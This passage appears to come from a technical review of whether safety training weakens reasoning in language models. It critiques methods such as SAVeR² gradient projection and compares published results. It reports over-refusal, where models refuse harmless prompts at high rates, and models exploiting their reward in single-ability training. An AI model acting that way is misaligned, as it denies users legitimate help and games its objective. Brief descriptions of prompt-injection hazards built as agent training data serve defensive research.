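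The objection is weaker for NSPO, even though it computes its projection only once. If every update satisfies $\Delta K=0$, so does the sum of any number of updates. If every layer's output on the recorded text stays the same, the next layer's inputs do too, so the original projection remains valid for that text.

In practice, the protection is approximate. Directions with eigenvalues below the threshold are unprotected, and small errors along them can add up. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's change separately, which can reintroduce some of the change that the projection removed.

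The hardest problem for reasoning models may be recording inputs that cover all the directions they use. These models can write more than 10,000 tokens on a single competition problem, and inputs recorded on 1,000 examples may miss some of those directions. Niu and colleagues did not test long chains of thought or a model trained to produce them.

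## Training reasoning and safety together

NSPO and OGPSA train a finished model on safety alone and protect its other skills by restricting its weight updates. A developer can instead include both safety and reasoning in the training objective.

When a model is trained in stages, the later stage doesn't reward it for keeping what it learned earlier. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models on six kinds of social interaction and found that, when the six were taught one after another, the results depended strongly on the order. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) gives the usual argument for mixing skills, which is that no skill is absent from training for long, so the model has less chance to forget it.

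Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$. Its safety is $3x-y$ and its reasoning is $3y-x$. Safety rises fastest in the direction $g_s=(3,-1)$ and reasoning in the direction $g_r=(-1,3)$. The table shows the effect of one step, with each direction multiplied by 0.1.

| Update | Direction | Change in safety | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | (3, −1) | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Reasoning only | (−1, 3) | −0.6 | +1.0 |
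| Sum of the two | (2, 2) | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In this example, the update for either goal alone harms the other, but the combined update improves both. A loss under sequential training therefore doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable. Joint training still limits the gain in reasoning, which rises by 0.4 when it could have risen by 1.0.

### How SAVeR² works

*SAVeR²* tries to remove that remaining drawback. The researchers applied the method to DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and to the full R1, which has 671 billion.

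Training starts with brief SFT on 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1. A stronger model writes the responses, which assess the request, name the harmful intent, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative. This warm-up is meant to give reinforcement learning some good responses to reward. The paper's description is hard to believe, though. One pass over 100 examples in batches of 128 is a single update, and the learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, yet the 1.5B model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 32.9% to 89.5%.

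The researchers then choose prompts of medium difficulty. The warmed-up model answers each candidate several times, and the prompt's difficulty is 1 minus the average reward. They discard the easiest 10% and sample mostly from prompts near the average difficulty of the rest. This avoids many prompts whose responses would all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal. With the four responses per prompt used here and a simple pass-or-fail reward, a prompt the model passes 95% of the time yields identical rewards 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a prompt it passes half the time. Training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge.

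Responses to harmful prompts earn separate rewards for recognizing the risk in the chain of thought, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful safe advice. GPT-4o assigns these rewards using written guidelines for each prompt, although the paper calls them "verifiable". Human graders agreed with GPT-4o 90% to 94% of the time. The rewards for reasoning tasks are easier to verify, since a program checks math answers and runs code against tests.

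Each update draws on both kinds of prompt. To measure what the safety part costs, the researchers compare the joint update with one that uses only the reasoning part. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ the weight on reasoning, the tax at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_t+\eta\beta g_r)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_{t+1})\approx-\eta\,(g_s\cdot g_r)$$

In the two-weight example, $g_s\cdot g_r$ is −6, so the tax is 0.6, the difference between 1.0 and 0.4. A negative product means that the gradients conflict, and in that case the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

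$$\tilde{g}_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

When the product is positive, the method leaves the safety gradient unchanged. It therefore keeps any direct benefit that safety training has for reasoning, which NSPO and OGPSA lose.

In the example, projection changes the safety gradient to (2.4, 0.8), and adding the reasoning gradient gives (1.4, 3.8). Reasoning now rises by 1.0, so the tax is zero, but safety rises by only 0.04. Projection shifts the loss from reasoning to safety because it removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning but leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged.

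To keep more of the safety gradient, the researchers also screen the reasoning examples. At each step they draw a pool of candidates and keep the ones that conflict least with safety. This weakens the protection for reasoning, because it removes the examples whose skills most need protecting. Suppose the safety gradient is (4, −3) and two reasoning examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their average, (0.5, 1), conflicts with the safety gradient and would trigger the projection. If the method keeps only the first example, it finds no conflict, so the safety update goes ahead unchanged and damages the skill in the second.

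The paper is also inconsistent about the final step. The main text adds the reasoning gradient to the update, but the pseudocode applies only the projected safety gradient. In that case, the reasoning data would only constrain the safety update.

### What the proposition proves

The paper's main theoretical result concerns the whole run. Let $L$ be the maximum rate at which the gradient of reasoning performance can change. One update then satisfies

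$$\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_{t+1})\ge\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_t)+\eta_t\,g_r\cdot(\tilde{g}_s+\beta g_r)-\frac{L\eta_t^2}{2}\lVert\tilde{g}_s+\beta g_r\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the first-order effect, meaning the effect if performance changed along a straight line. Projection ensures that $g_r\cdot\tilde{g}_s$ is never negative, so this term can't lower reasoning. Adding up the steps leaves only the last term, and the total loss of reasoning is at most

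$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\lVert\tilde{g}_s+\beta g_r\rVert^2$$

This is what *SAVeR²* means by a cumulative first-order tax that is not positive. The remaining loss comes from curvature and can add up. With $L=10$, updates of length 1 and 160 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.08, or 8 points of accuracy if performance runs from 0 to 1. Nobody knows $L$ for these models, so the actual bound can't be calculated.

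The bound also compares the final model with the starting model, whereas the per-step tax compares each update with an update on reasoning data alone. So even if the bound holds, the final model may reason worse than it would have without safety data, and only a control run without that data can detect this loss.

The proof assumes exact gradients for all of reasoning, but training estimates them from small batches that the screening has skewed. The proposition also sets no lower limit on safety. If the two goals were directly opposed, the model would keep its reasoning and never become safer, yet still satisfy the proposition. The result is therefore compatible with a fundamental trade-off.

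The frequency of gradient conflicts would be much more informative, but *SAVeR²* doesn't report it, even though its algorithm computes the product at every step. *CORD* (2026) shows that such a count is practical. While training a shopping agent, it recorded the gradients of two other objectives, task reward and imitation of a teacher, and found that they conflicted in 1,322 of 2,741 batches (48.2%). Unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time, so the size of the cosine matters as well as its sign. Researchers would also need to count conflicts before discarding the conflicting examples.

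### The measured results

The table compares joint training with ordinary GRPO on a single safety reward. The reasoning score is the average of AIME 2024, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU, and all figures are percentages.

| | Safe answers, WildJailbreak, before | After joint training | Reasoning before | After GRPO on safety | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.0 | 98.0 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
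| 7B | 53.2 | 98.4 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 56.0 | 100.0 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

The averages barely moved, and joint training did better than safety training alone at every size. The small gains aren't reliable. At 1.5B, one more AIME problem and eleven more HumanEval problems account for more than the whole increase in the average. The 7B model solved ten fewer of LiveCodeBench's 166 problems, and the 14B model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, which is much less noisy because it has thousands of questions. None of these runs has a control trained on the reasoning data alone.

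The researchers also removed parts of the method from the 7B run:

| | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without projection | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Without the consistency reward | 91.8 | 30.1 |

The differences are too small to support their conclusion that mixing in reasoning data and projecting the gradient both protect reasoning. With projection, the model solved about 12 more problems on MATH500 and 2 more on LiveCodeBench. Removing the consistency reward, which concerns only safety, lowered the LiveCodeBench score as much as removing all the reasoning data did.

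Over-refusal is a bigger problem. The 7B model's headline safety scores match those of a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. That version refused 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training mixture reduced over-refusal to 22.3%, but it also lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. The paper doesn't give reasoning scores for the version trained with these prompts, so it doesn't show that any one 7B model was safe, reasoned well and answered most harmless prompts.

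Joint training of a 671-billion-parameter model raised the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risk from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's MMLU score, the only capability score reported for it, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Joint training after a reasoning stage

In *CoSMo-RL*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a simpler kind of joint training, mainly on models that take images as well as text. They fine-tuned each model on long chains of thought from stronger models, then ran reinforcement learning in two stages, first on general ability and then on safety, moral values and general ability together. In the second stage, they added up the rewards without any projection. They started with general ability so that the easier safety goals wouldn't overshadow it, and kept it in the second stage to balance the goals. They left safety until later because models often forget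 it during further training on complex tasks.

Their most relevant result comes from a text-only model, DeepSeek's distilled 70B, because it could already reason at length. All figures are percentages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 62.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 58.1 |
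| MATH500 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| LiveBench | 40.0 | 48.0 |

The model became much safer and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts, and its average on the five capability tests rose by 4.3 points. Taken at face value, this refutes the claim that further training can't make a finished reasoning model safe without weakening its reasoning. It doesn't refute the same claim about small updates, because the program was long and included new reasoning training. Ding and colleagues also didn't run the program without its safety data, so that data may have made the capability gain smaller than it would otherwise have been.

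The paper's main model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, may show such a trade-off in instruction following. Its average on five multimodal reasoning tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%, but its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The paper calls this "no significant drop", but IFEval has 541 prompts, so the fall is nearly five standard errors. The discussion section does acknowledge a tension between safety and instruction following, but the fall could come from the reasoning training as easily as from the safety training.

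The paper's comparison of joint and staged training doesn't settle this either, because every version includes safety training. The versions differ in whether the model learns from images and text together or one after the other.

### A comparison with the safety data left out

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran the missing control for an agent that operates a computer by viewing screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on recorded examples of 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 tasks in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes, and 81 refusals.

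To make the hazard examples, they took a working task and added a danger, such as a fake pop-up, a phishing page or malicious instructions in a file. The user's goal and the program that checks the result stayed the same. They kept a recording only if the agent finished the task without triggering the hazard, so giving up didn't count as safe.

They then trained versions on different mixtures for the same number of steps. OSWorld measures the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completes successfully. OS-BLIND measures the percentage of cases in which the agent avoids doing harm when an innocent instruction leads it into a risky situation.

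| Training data | OSWorld | Attacks avoided, OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 49.03 | 6.70 |
| Tasks and hazards | 53.19 | 13.00 |
| Tasks and refusals | 48.48 | 67.70 |
| Tasks and extra refusals | 43.21 | 66.70 |
| All three | 49.72 | 66.30 |

The model trained on the full mixture avoided ten times as many attacks as the model trained on tasks alone, and did just as well on ordinary tasks. Detecting a hidden loss of performance requires this kind of comparison, and this one showed none overall.

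The refusals may still have lowered task success, with the hazard examples offsetting the loss. Adding refusals to tasks and hazards lowered task success by 3.5 points, while adding them to tasks alone lowered it by 0.6. OSWorld has about 370 tasks, and the standard error of a difference is nearly 4 points, so the data are compatible with no loss or a moderate one. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals lowered task success further, by 6.5 points, without improving safety. That fits the evidence on habits, which suggests that the agent benefits from seeing when to continue as well as when to stop.

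OS-BLIND doesn't distinguish between avoiding a hazard, refusing the task and failing at it, so some of the avoided attacks may be unnecessary refusals. Operating a computer is also a different skill from solving competition problems, so the result may not carry over to long mathematical reasoning.

After the joint stage, Kang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success. The OSWorld score rose from 49.72% to 54.17%, while the share of attacks avoided fell only from 66.30% to 64.30%. So a later stage with no safety reward can preserve most of the model's safety, at least at the very low learning rate they used (2 × 10⁻⁷). The order of training stages seems to matter less when the later updates are small and on-policy.

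### Evidence from model developers

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from each stage of Olmo 3's training, which makes the model unusually useful for studying this question. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B version's two main branches, Instruct (a chat model) and Think (a reasoning model), which share a base model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

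| | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

The Think model became much safer during the same SFT stage that taught it to write long chains of thought, so a model can evidently learn to reason and to refuse at the same time. The Think branch was less safe than the Instruct branch throughout, by 3.7 and 5.6 points at the end. Latif and colleagues caution that the branches used different data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap.

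They also tested versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Training on math lowered the unsafe rate from 39.0% to 35.1% on one benchmark and raised it from 35.4% to 39.2% on the other, so it had no consistent effect. But the base model rarely refused requests to begin with, so training could not have reduced refusals by much.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes tracking the average of several safety tests during training and keeping four others back for the finished models, which reduces the risk of tuning the model to its own tests. But safety scores at each stage can't show whether the safety data weakened the model's reasoning, or by how much. OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment made models safer by rewarding them for deliberating about safety, though that result doesn't show the effect on reasoning either.

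*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which every stage trains instruction following, human preferences and tool use together, and later stages add safety. The developers found that when they trained one ability alone, the model often learned to exploit that ability's reward and got worse at the others.

Two other developers train the skills separately and then combine them in one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate specialists for safety, abstention, mathematics and code, among others, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an agentic and reasoning expert with an alignment expert. In both, a single student model writes its own responses, and the specialist for that kind of task supplies the target probabilities for each token, much as OPSA's teacher does. The student learns from the math specialist on a math problem and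 from the safety specialist on a harmful request. The two sets of targets conflict directly only where the prompts overlap, which is the condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem. However, the developers' choice of this method is weak evidence that it has no drawbacks.

### Lost ability, refusals and filters

A model can score lower after safety training because it has become worse at the task or because it declines to do it. An experiment in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) separates these causes better than most. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts only, so this was not joint training. One version earned a reward when a classifier judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. The other earned a score for helpfulness, with a large penalty for unsafe content and a smaller one for refusing. The table gives results in percent, with thinking switched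 on.

| | Safe responses | Refusals | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 6.5 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 97.4 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The version rewarded only for safety refused 95.2% of the safety test's prompts but solved competition problems about as well as before, so its extreme caution was limited to certain prompts. The more helpful version refused far less but scored lower on AIME and GPQA. Its 4.7-point fall on GPQA is about one standard error and may be noise. Even so, the refusal rate doesn't predict how much ability a model has lost. The helpful version's safety is also less certain than it appears in the table, because a second judge rated only 83.4% of its responses safe.

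Refusals can also come from outside the model. Qwen3Guard, for example, is a classifier that developers can place around a model to block unsafe prompts or responses. If a model solves 60% of a set of biology questions and a filter blocks 10% of the questions at random, its measured score falls to 54%, even though its weights and reasoning ability haven't changed.

How much a filter blocks depends on the developer's policy. The classifier Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" category, which a developer can treat as safe or unsafe. Treating it as unsafe raised the 4B version's F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, from 76.3 to 90.8 against one benchmark's labels and lowered it from 80.7 to 68.3 against another's. Two products built on the same model could therefore get different scores on the same science test because their developers chose different filter policies. To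 measure a safety tax on ability, researchers need to test the model without its filters and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
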